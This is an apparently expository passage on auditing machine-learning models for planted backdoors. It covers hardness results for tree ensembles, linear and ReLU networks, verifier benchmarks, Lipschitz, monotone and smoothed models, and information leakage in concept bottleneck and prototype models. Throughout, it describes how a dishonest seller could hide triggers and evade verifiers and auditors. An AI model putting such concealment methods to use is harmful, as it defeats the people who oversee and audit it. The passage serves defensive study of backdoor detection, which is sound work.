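Boosted trees and random forests combine the outputs of many trees and compare the total with a cutoff. A single tree's answer depends on one leaf, but for a sum of trees the auditor has to pick one leaf from every tree, and the paths to those leaves must not contradict one another. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of leaves.

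Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that any method that avoids this difficulty in every case would also solve 3-SAT. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any choice of true-or-false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃". This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that an algorithm that quickly solved every case would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

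The proof turns each clause into a tree with three questions and four leaves. If there are 13 clauses, the leaf reached when the clause is false adds −13 to the total, and the other three leaves add 1 each. An input that makes all 13 clauses true gets a total of 13. An input that makes even one clause false gets at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble therefore approves an input exactly when the input satisfies every clause. As with a linear score, the cutoff can single out one input even though the total has low degree.

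Limiting the number of trees helps, but limiting their size doesn't, because the trees in this proof are already tiny. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have at most a billion combinations of leaves, and for any fixed number of trees, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with tree size. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for several questions about why an ensemble made a decision. They also found that these questions become hard for ensembles of only two linear models.

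### Linear scores and neural networks

For a single linear score, the auditor can work out from the weights whether any input passes the cutoff and whether *k* changes are enough to reverse a decision. Comparing two scores can be much harder. Suppose two models use the same whole-number weights on yes-or-no features, but one approves totals of 1,000,000 or more and the other approves totals of 1,000,001 or more. They disagree only on inputs that total exactly 1,000,000. To find out whether such an input exists, the auditor must decide whether some of the weights add up to exactly that target, which is the subset sum problem and is NP-complete. Two linear models are enough to make an ensemble hard to check for the same reason, since one can require a total of at least 1,000,000 and the other a total of at most 1,000,000, and only an input that hits the target exactly meets both conditions.

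Counting is hard for linear scores too. Barceló and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem. But if the weights are small whole numbers, the auditor can tabulate how many inputs produce each total. With 50 features and weights from 0 to 100, the table has at most 5,001 totals.

A ReLU network needs only one hidden layer to encode 3-SAT. For the clause "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃", the unit max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network accepts an input if the units for all the clauses add up to 0. If inputs can take values between 0 and 1, two more units per feature can compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that its hardness results for ReLU networks extend to any architecture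 at least as expressive, including transformers.

In the table, "fast" means polynomial time for inputs made of yes-or-no features, and "hard" means that a fast method for every case would also solve every NP-complete problem fast. The entry for comparing trees follows from the leaf-by-leaf method, and the entry for comparing linear scores follows from subset sum.

| Model class | Does any input get output *y*? | Do two models agree everywhere? | How many inputs get *y*? | Can *k* changes flip the answer? | Source |
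|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Barceló and colleagues |
| Ordered decision diagram | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Darwiche and Marquis; Barceló and colleagues |
| Free decision diagram | Fast | Fast with a randomized test | Fast | Fast | Darwiche and Marquis; Barceló and colleagues |
| Linear score with a cutoff | Fast | Hard | Hard | Fast | Barceló and colleagues |
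| Sum of a few trees | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Bassan and colleagues |
| Sum of many trees | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Kantchelian and colleagues; Bassan and colleagues |
| AND of three-part clauses (3-CNF) | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Darwiche and Marquis |
| ReLU network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Barceló and colleagues |

Much of this work aims to explain decisions, but some explanations also work as audits. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision, whatever values the other features take. If everything except the last two digits of the loan amount is a sufficient reason for a rejection, Snoogle can't reverse the rejection by changing those digits. Barceló and colleagues showed that checking a proposed sufficient reason is fast for free diagrams and linear scores and hard for ReLU networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete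 even for a single decision tree, so even a model that is easy to audit can be hard to explain briefly.

### Hard to check but easy to guard

Suppose the bank's software contains an override that should never approve anyone. The override takes 300 yes-or-no features and has 1,500 rules of the form "reject if *x*₁ is 0, *x*₂ is 1 and *x*₃ is 0", and it ends with "otherwise approve". It approves exactly the inputs that satisfy 1,500 clauses, one per rule, such as "*x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is 0 or *x*₃ is 1". An AND of clauses with at most three parts each is called a 3-CNF.

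Each clause is false on one input in eight, so if the clauses are random, an input satisfies all 1,500 with probability (7/8)^1,500, or about 10^(−87). Random testing would therefore almost never find an approved input. Nearly all such formulas approve no inputs at all. In experiments, random 3-CNF formulas usually stop having any solution at around 4.27 clauses per variable, and this one has five. The average is still about 2,000 approved inputs per formula, because there are about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs and a few formulas approve a great many of them.

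Snoogle therefore has to plant a trigger. The simplest way is to choose a secret input and keep only the random clauses that it satisfies, but this leaves statistical evidence. Each clause has eight possible patterns of true and false parts under the secret input, and Snoogle discards the one in which all three parts are false. Any given part is true in four of the remaining seven, so each variable appears in the form that matches the secret about 57 percent of the time. With about 15 appearances per variable, an auditor who guesses each secret bit from the variable's more common form will get about 70 percent of them right. The imbalances across all 300 variables are also almost four standard deviations larger than chance would produce, which reveals that someone planted a solution.

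A more careful seller can balance the two forms, and researchers believe that suitably balanced solutions are hard to detect when the formula is large. But 300 variables are probably too few, because in 2001 Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen reported a solver that could settle hard random formulas with up to 700.

Snoogle can use cryptography to get a stronger guarantee. The password checks that fit into AC0 also fit into a 3-CNF if the input includes every gate's value, because four clauses are enough to check a two-input gate. As in AC0, a one-way function then hides the password, and a pseudorandom generator hides whether any password works.

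Presence detection and trigger finding can thus both be infeasible for a 3-CNF. Run-time flagging is trivial in this example: the override should never approve anyone, so the bank can stop any application the override approves. Removal is just as easy, since the bank can replace the override with a constant "no".

The auditor could flag the trigger even if she didn't know what the override was meant to do. 3-CNF formulas are defendable against a randomly chosen trigger because they are PAC learnable, as Leslie Valiant showed in 1984. His learner starts with every possible clause, which for 300 variables includes about 36 million with three different variables, and deletes each clause that an approved example makes false. If the random examples include no approvals, the learner keeps every clause. Those clauses contradict one another, so the relearned formula rejects every input, including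 the trigger.

The override also shows that a model with readable parts can still be hard to check. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports that decision lists look simpler than decision trees but are much harder to explain. Each rule in the override's list is easy to read, but the last line applies only to inputs that match none of the 1,500 rules. In a tree, the path to each leaf defines exactly which inputs reach it.

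### What solvers can check in practice

An NP-completeness proof shows that some models in a class are hard to check, assuming no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, but the models people train may not be among them. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the smallest change to a tree ensemble's input that changes its classification as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program has a variable for each question and each leaf. Its conditions require exactly one active leaf per tree, answers that match the path to each active leaf, and a total score on the other side of the classification cutoff. The researchers found the running times acceptable for common models. On images of handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests were easier to fool than any other type of model they tested, including linear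 models and a neural network.

Verifiers for neural networks usually combine bounds with case splitting. If the permitted changes to an input keep the value arriving at a ReLU between 2 and 5, the unit is always on, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If the value, *z*, can range from −1 to 3, the unit's output must lie between 0 and ¾(*z* + 1). The verifier combines such limits layer by layer into limits on the network's output. If these rule out the bad output, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and repeats the calculation for each. The number of cases can double with every split, but a small region of inputs leaves few units to split.

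The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It was tested on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Those checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

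The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or about 94 percent, on a single cloud machine with one graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The time limits marked "about" in the table are each benchmark's total time divided by its number of problems.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs covered by each problem | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
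|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set limits, with 2–6 inputs | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| 3-SAT formulas as networks | Up to 35,000 | All values from 0 to 1, with 2–100 inputs | About 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one image | About 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
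| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of at most 1/255 to each color value of one image | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | Not listed | Small changes to one image | About 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how difficult a network is to verify. The VGG-16 network is roughly 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems. The range of inputs a proof covers matters at least as much as its difficulty. A proof about small changes to one image doesn't rule out a trigger that looks nothing like that image. The problems that cover a whole input space mostly involve networks with very few inputs.

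A bank whose form has only five numerical fields might be able to check a small network on every possible application. To test whether the last digits of the loan amount matter, the verifier would have to compare two runs of the network whose inputs differ only in that amount. The competition's new format for specifying properties can express comparisons between several runs or networks.

One benchmark comes close to testing the search for planted triggers, because it contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual method, following the network's gradient, tends to miss. A deliberately simple tool that uses this method found none of them, while the two best tools found 45 and 39. These counterexamples don't rely on cryptography, so the result is little evidence of whether the tools could find a signature check hidden by a seller.

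A seller can also make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. The Relusplitter benchmark does this by rewriting networks so that more of their units could be either on or off. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 of the benchmark's problems, but the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved only 94. The bank can protect itself by refusing any network that the verifier can't finish checking in the agreed time, but this rule would also reject some honest sellers' networks. When a competition organizer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained to be verifiable, about 5 percent were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

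The bank also has to trust the verifier. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is only as reliable as the software behind it. One tool, ACT, marked all 200 transformer properties as proved. The benchmark is a weak test of whether those results are right, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

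Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers model networks as using exact arithmetic, while real networks round. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used this difference to build a backdoor that a leading verifier missed. Tiny random changes to the network's weights defeated their particular attack.

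## What do Lipschitz, monotonicity and smoothness constraints rule out?

A verifier checks a network after training, and some networks are too hard for it to check. The bank can instead write a rule into the contract, for example that a small change to the input may never change the score much, or that a higher income may never lower it. Such a rule applies to every input, so it limits what a trigger can do in a model that obeys it, even if nobody knows whether a trigger exists.

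### How far a small change can move the score

A function *f* is *L*-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between them. A trigger that changes an application by a distance *r* therefore moves the score by at most *Lr*. If the score is a margin *M* away from the cutoff, no change shorter than *M*/*L* can reverse the decision.

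When a model chooses among several classes, *M* is the gap between the two highest scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the safe distance is then *M*/(√2·*L*), because a change to the input can lower the highest score while raising another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for other distance measures.

Suppose the bank measures loan amounts in units of $10,000 and the score has *L* = 4. Changing the last two digits of the amount then moves the score by less than 0.04, so Snoogle's trick works only very close to the cutoff, as it does with a single linear score. No change shorter than 0.5 will help someone rejected by 2 points, whether it alters the amount alone by less than $5,000 or combines smaller changes to several fields.

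A Lipschitz bound also rules out the bump one billionth wide that a copy of a ReLU network can miss, because the bump's sides have a slope of four billion.

### What a Lipschitz model can still hide

Larger changes in the input can still have large effects on the score. Ticking a box changes a feature from 0 to 1, so with *L* = 4 it can add 4 points. If the form records the date in years, the score can rise by 2 points over six months, which could be enough for a model that passes every test this spring to approve bad loans in the autumn.

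For text, Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance in edits. A certificate covering two edits rules out small misspellings as triggers, but not added sentences, which take many more edits.

The Lipschitz bound also doesn't limit how rare a trigger can be. The function max(0, 1 − ‖x − t‖) is 1-Lipschitz. If all features are 0 or 1, it equals 1 on the trigger *t* and 0 on all other inputs, which are at least 1 away from *t*.

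Even a complete signature check can be 1-Lipschitz. Snoogle can build one by taking the circuit that verifies signatures and replacing each AND with a minimum, each OR with a maximum and each NOT *x* with 1 − *x*. The new circuit gives the same answers as the old one on 0s and 1s. If no input feature changes by more than *r*, no gate's output changes by more than *r*, so the circuit is 1-Lipschitz.

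The safe distance doesn't help with run-time flagging. Brau and colleagues point out that it shows a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a trigger gets an application approved by a wide margin, that application also has a large safe distance. Also requiring outputs to move by some minimum amount doesn't solve the problem, because the collisions planted in a random first layer survive when the later layers obey both limits.

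### Where the bound comes from

A black-box auditor can't establish *L* for an arbitrary model because her queries may miss a steep spot, but a white-box auditor can calculate an upper bound layer by layer. A weight matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm (its largest singular value), and a ReLU never stretches them, so the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds *L* for the whole network.

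This bound can be far too high. The network ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) returns *x*, so its true *L* is 1. But its two layers each have norm √2, so the product is 2. Ten copies in a row still return *x*, but the product grows to 1,024, so the auditor would calculate a safe distance 1,024 times too small.

The exact Lipschitz constant *L* is hard to find because a ReLU network's slope depends on which units are active. In a network with one hidden layer, each active unit adds its weight vector times its output weight to the slope. *L* is the length of the longest sum that any possible combination of active units produces. Some contributions partly cancel others, so the auditor can't find that combination by considering each unit separately. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that finding *L* is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

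The usual solution is to build the network so that the product is small. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distances, so a network with orthogonal weight matrices and ReLUs has *L* at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such networks:

- The trainer can penalize matrices for not being orthogonal, which only gets them close.
- The trainer can calculate each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1.
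- The training algorithm can move only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Such designs need not exclude any function that the bound permits. Brau and colleagues report that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLUs and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded region. These functions include the ones with hidden triggers described above.

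A bank whose contract required a safe distance of 1 would reject the cosine network whether or not anyone had tampered with it. With a million features and 10,000 inputs, the network's random table stretches some directions by a factor of about 1,100, and the 2π inside the cosine raises the Lipschitz bound to about 6,900. If the output weights have length 1, the score can't exceed 1,000, so the bound guarantees a safe distance of at most about 0.14.

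Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant *L* over unbounded inputs, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another. Researchers have designed Lipschitz replacements for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

Calculation errors can also invalidate a certificate. The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the safe distance look too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in one certification program. The program certified 98.42 percent of a set of digit images at a distance of 1.58, although a larger share had adversarial examples within that distance.

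### Accuracy and radius

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of test images that the largest networks classified correctly, and the percentage that were both classified correctly and certified at various distances. Distances are measured with color values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images | Correct | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 | At 1 |
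|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, with artificial training images added | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), trained for 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

Training for the larger distance on ImageNet lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. More data helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

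These distances are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and spreading a change of length 0.14 evenly over them shifts each by less than one of 256 brightness levels. Adding a white square three pixels wide to a black background is a change of length 5.2. The certificates therefore rule out faint noise triggers but not visible stickers.

### Averaging over noise

The bank can also impose a limit on a model it already has. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed neutralizing backdoors with randomized smoothing. If the model's output *h*(*x*) always lies between −1 and 1, the bank replaces it with

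h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t),

where *t* adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. The bank estimates the average by querying the model on many noisy copies of the application. By their formula, about 740 copies give the average to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, and about 74,000 give it to within 0.01.

Suppose a customer changes an application by a distance *r* much smaller than σ. The noisy copies of the old and new applications form two clouds that overlap almost completely. The model gives the same output at any point the clouds share, so its average outputs over the two clouds can differ only because of the small part that doesn't overlap.

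Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averages differ by at most about 3.8*r*/σ, and calculating the overlap directly lowers the bound to about 0.8*r*/σ. The bound holds for any model, including one built maliciously.

For yes-or-no decisions, the bank can take a majority vote over the noisy copies. Alam and Saalmann cite a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter that the vote can't change if the input moves by less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the winning answer's share of the vote. A fraction *p* of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, the input can move by up to 1.16 without changing a 99 percent majority, but only by 0.13 without changing a 60 percent majority.

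To choose σ, the bank has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Suppose its form has five numerical fields scaled from 0 to 1, with loan amounts up to $50,000. Changing the last two digits of the loan amount then shifts the scaled value by at most 0.002. To keep the effect below 0.25, the bank needs a σ of about 0.0063, which adds noise of about $320 to the loan amount.

Smoothing reduces accuracy because it also blurs the correct pattern. Noise of size σ in each of *d* features moves an application by about σ√*d*. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct function is *L*-Lipschitz and applications are spread uniformly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2*L*σ√*d* to the average error. With *L* = 2 and *d* = 5, smoothing enough to stop the last-digits trigger adds at most 0.06, where the largest possible error is 2.

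For a trigger that changes the amount by $5,000, σ would have to be 0.32, or $16,000 of noise. The bound on the added error would be 2.9, which guarantees nothing. The actual added error may be much smaller, and the bank can measure it on labeled applications. Doing so doesn't weaken the protection, because the protection doesn't depend on any assumption about the data.

If Snoogle knows σ, he can use a larger change. For yes-or-no features, the noise consists of random flips. If the bank flips each feature with probability 1 percent, a 256-bit signature survives intact less than 8 percent of the time, so the signature has little effect on the average. But Snoogle could write each bit 25 times and have the model take a majority vote before checking the signature. The signature would then almost always survive, although it would need 6,400 features. Smoothing also fails if Snoogle has corrupted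 every answer near an input.

### What monotone models rule out

A model is monotone if raising any feature never lowers its output. The bank first reverses the sign of features that should count against an applicant, such as the amount requested.

Monotonicity lets an auditor find the full range of a model's output with only two evaluations, even with black-box access. If each feature can vary between its own lower and upper limit, the output is lowest when every feature is at its lower limit and highest when every feature is at its upper limit. For 50 yes-or-no features, checking every combination instead would take about 10^15 evaluations.

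If some features shouldn't matter, she can set them all to their lower limits and then all to their upper limits. If the output is the same both times, no combination of values for those features can change the output for that application.

Under a monotone model, an applicant can't get a better result by looking worse. If the model approves a request for $20,013, it must also approve the same applicant for $20,000, so using a special pattern of final digits can't help an applicant more than asking for slightly less would.

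Monotonicity still allows triggers made of improvements, such as a slightly higher stated income that raises the score far more than it should. Names, addresses and dates have no natural order, so the bank would usually exempt them from the rule, and Snoogle can hide triggers in them. Triggers can also be rare, since the AND of 100 bits is monotone.

### Slice functions

Monotonicity doesn't restrict how a function's outputs on two inputs compare when neither input can be reached from the other by raising features alone. This is true of any two different inputs with the same number of 1s. A slice function outputs 0 on inputs with fewer than *k* ones and 1 on inputs with more than *k*. Its designer can choose the output for each input with exactly *k* ones, and the function remains monotone. With 100 features and *k* = 50, the designer can choose the outputs on about 10^29 inputs, or 8 percent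 of the total. The two-corner check returns 0 and 1 regardless of these choices.

Monotone circuits for slice functions don't need to be much larger than ordinary circuits. A monotone circuit contains only AND and OR gates, so the designer must replace every NOT. If exactly *k* features are 1, "feature *i* is 0" means the same as "at least *k* of the other features are 1", which a monotone circuit can check. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for the Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (2023) explains that any circuit with *s* gates has a monotone version that agrees with it on the slice and has about 2*s* gates, plus a number polynomial in *n*.

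An ordinary form can put every honest application on one slice. Suppose it has 50 questions, each with a "yes" box and a "no" box, and applicants tick one box per question. Every valid form then has exactly 50 of its 100 boxes ticked. Snoogle can use the "no" box wherever a circuit needs NOT "yes", so a monotone circuit can compute any function of the answers, including a signature check. The auditor's upper corner is a form with both boxes ticked for every question, which no applicant would submit. The bank can prevent this by recording each answer as a single feature and deciding in advance which answer counts as higher.

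Monotonicity makes some classes easier to learn. Dachman-Soled, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Monotone Functions*, note that an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size monotone decision trees to any fixed accuracy from uniformly random examples. The best algorithm they cite for general trees takes *n*^(log *n*) time, up to a constant in the exponent.

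But they also prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all monotone circuits of polynomial size, even one that chooses its own queries. They start by placing a pseudorandom function on the middle slice, where a learner can only guess. With 100 features, that alone limits accuracy to about 96 percent. They then feed many copies of this function, each with its own inputs, into a monotone function whose output is sensitive to small random changes. The learner's uncertainty about each copy adds up until accuracy can barely exceed one half. This result is nearly the strongest possible, because a simple algorithm can learn every monotone function to an accuracy of one half plus a constant times 1/√*n*.

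An auditor therefore can't count on relearning a monotone circuit to flag triggers. Under the assumptions behind the punctured-key attack, other methods fail too. In that game the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs, so he can restrict it to forms with paired boxes. He then converts both obfuscated circuits to monotone ones. The conversion is efficient and public, so an auditor who could tell the converted circuits apart could also tell the originals apart.

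Requiring a model to be both monotone and Lipschitz doesn't rule out hidden behaviors. If Snoogle replaces the AND and OR gates of a monotone signature check with minimums and maximums, the check remains monotone and is also 1-Lipschitz.

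## Can a model built to be interpretable carry hidden information?

Limiting how a model's output may change doesn't reveal how the model reaches a decision. The bank could instead ask for a model that bases its decisions on quantities people understand. But in two popular designs of this kind, people can interpret only the last part of the model, and the neural network that feeds it can pass along hidden information.

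### A readable last step

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A neural network scores a list of concepts chosen by people, such as "has a curved beak", and a simpler label predictor predicts the answer from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The label predictor is a single linear layer with 112 weights for each species. A user can see which concepts led to "crow", correct one that the network got wrong, and see whether the answer changes.

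An auditor can read all 22,400 of these weights, but they show only how the model uses the concept scores. The network that produces the scores is an ordinary image classifier, so it can contain a signature check. If Snoogle sold the model, a customer with a valid signature could switch on whichever concepts lead to the answer he wants.

Someone who compared the displayed concepts with the photograph might notice that they were false. But a trigger can also work without changing which concepts appear to be present. In two of the three versions that Koh and colleagues trained, the label predictor receives raw scores instead of probabilities. A raw score of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3 percent, and a score of 10 to 99.995 percent. The user sees the concept marked as present in both cases, but if the concept has a weight of 1 for a species, the higher score adds five more points to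 that species' total.

### How much the scores can carry

If each score is a 32-bit number, 112 scores can carry up to 3,584 bits. Naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8.

Two scores can identify the species, even if both must stay between 0.9 and 1. The network can assign each species a point on a small circle, with the two scores as its coordinates. A linear label predictor can then find the nearest of the 200 points, because comparing distances to fixed points only requires comparing weighted sums. The user would see two concepts scored as present in every photograph.

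Honest training also puts extra information into the scores, an effect researchers call leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so they carry no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a label predictor trained on the scores could tell odd from even 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, although the scoring network had never been trained on that task. The scores depend on how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which differs from digit to digit.

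Leakage can be much greater when both parts of the model are trained together, because training then rewards the network for passing on anything that helps predict the label. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on knee x-rays by allowing each model only one of ten medical concepts. Predicting the severity of arthritis from the concept's true value gave a root-mean-square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, even though their label predictors received only a single concept score. Koh and colleagues reported an error of 0.44 for an ordinary network that uses no concepts.

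### What the remedies remove and cost

One remedy is independent training, in which the label predictor learns from people's concept labels instead of the network's scores, so it never learns to use the extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that this may be the only one of the three training methods that works as intended. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, independent training had an error rate of 24.0 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for joint training.

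Independent training doesn't make the network use the right part of the image. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the "wing pattern" concept, the map highlighted the whole bird, though they caution that such maps may be unreliable. A dishonest seller can also still choose scores that produce the answer he wants, because he knows the label predictor's weights.

Another remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no values, which reduces the capacity from 3,584 bits to 112. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares this with passing on the scores. It also tests predicting the concepts one at a time, so that each prediction can take the earlier ones into account. The table gives the percentage of bird photographs for which each model got all 112 concepts right, and the percentage for which it got the species right.

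| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, independent training | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Scores, joint training that strongly favors the species | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Yes-or-no values | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted one at a time | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The jointly trained model almost never got every concept right, but it identified the species about as well as the best binary model. Replacing its scores with the correct concepts made its answers worse, because this erased the leaked information. The best binary model improved with corrections, but took about five times as long to train as the models that pass on scores.

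Even 112 bits are far more than the 8 needed to identify a species. Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no values can also leak information. They defined 100 meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images. The correct yes-or-no values of these concepts distinguished odd digits from even ones with 78 percent accuracy. Using the network's scores instead gave 92 percent accuracy.

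*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with the bird results. The standard version of the data gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. A network that recognizes the species by any means can therefore infer all 112 labels correctly, including the color of legs hidden in the photograph. The two percentages in the last row of Havasi and colleagues' results are nearly equal, as they would be if the model did this, but that doesn't prove it.

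Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels differ from what people recorded for individual photographs on about 18 percent of concepts, or about 20 per photograph. A bank that relied on people to spot false concepts would therefore get many false alarms from an honest model trained on such labels.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, removing leakage also lowers accuracy. In a toy problem from Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts are true. Knowing only two of them gives at most 75 percent accuracy, because the third decides the answer whenever those two differ. A jointly trained model with scores for only two concepts was right more than 90 percent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be necessary in such cases.

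Havasi and colleagues deal with missing concepts by adding a side channel of up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no values that the network learns. This recovered the accuracy that binary models lost when the researchers withheld some concepts. The user can switch the side channel off so that the answer depends only on the named concepts, but the model then loses that accuracy again. While the side channel is on, the decision also depends on values that the auditor can't interpret.

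*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes a training penalty on any information in a score beyond what its concept requires. The penalty reduces leakage on average, so, like a limit on Fourier weight, it has almost no effect on a rare trigger. The bank would also have to make sure that Snoogle applied the penalty.

### Measuring leakage

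Leakage measures are usually averages over ordinary inputs, so they miss rare triggers. They can also miss a model that doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. One measure in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares how much information a predicted concept and its true value each carry about the label. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, while a design called ECBM scored 0.0017. ECBM predicts the label from the image, so its concepts don't have to carry extra information.

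Saralajew and colleagues instead tested how much of a model's accuracy they could reproduce from the displayed scores. They examined a concept embedding model, which represents each concept internally as a list of numbers but displays a single score for it. When trained on labels for individual photographs, the model identified 67.5 percent of birds correctly. Linear classifiers identified 52.2 percent correctly using only the displayed scores and 68.6 percent using the internal lists. Much of the model's accuracy therefore depended on numbers the user never sees.

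They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a version of the model trained on species-level labels, this lowered the displayed score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases, with little warning for a user watching the scores.

### What a prototype explains

A prototype network explains a decision by showing that part of the input resembles part of a training example. For a photograph of a bird, it might highlight the wing and display a similar wing from the training set.

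In ProtoPNet, a well-known 2019 design, a neural network turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers describing different places in the image. Each prototype is a feature vector from a training image. For each prototype, the model finds the closest vector in the grid and converts the distance into a similarity score. A linear layer then adds up the scores for each species.

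The auditor can read the linear layer and look at every prototype. The display shows her which training patch has the closest features, but not why the network gives the two patches similar features. The patches might have the same color or shape, or Snoogle's network might have detected a signature and copied the prototype's vector into the grid.

The highlighted patch may not contain whatever raised the score. Saralajew and colleagues note that in common image networks, each feature vector can depend on most or all of the photograph. A trigger in a corner of the image could therefore raise the similarity score for a wing prototype while the display highlights a real wing. Researchers have also manipulated prototype networks to make their explanations misleading.

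Limiting how much of the image each vector can depend on solves part of this problem. Saralajew and colleagues tried this in concept models, using a network in which each vector depends only on a 33-by-33-pixel patch. Average concept accuracy fell from 95.8 to 90.4 percent. The share of birds that a linear classifier could identify from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent.

The patch behind a score then contains everything that determined the score, but it may not show the body part that the concept describes. With species-level labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the right spot 80 percent of the time, compared with only 18 percent for body concepts. The model often used the head as evidence for concepts about other parts, probably because the head is useful for telling species apart. A small patch also has plenty of room for a trigger. At 8 bits per color value, 33 by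 33 pixels hold about 26,000 bits, and a signature might need 1,000.

### Models whose every part fits on a plot

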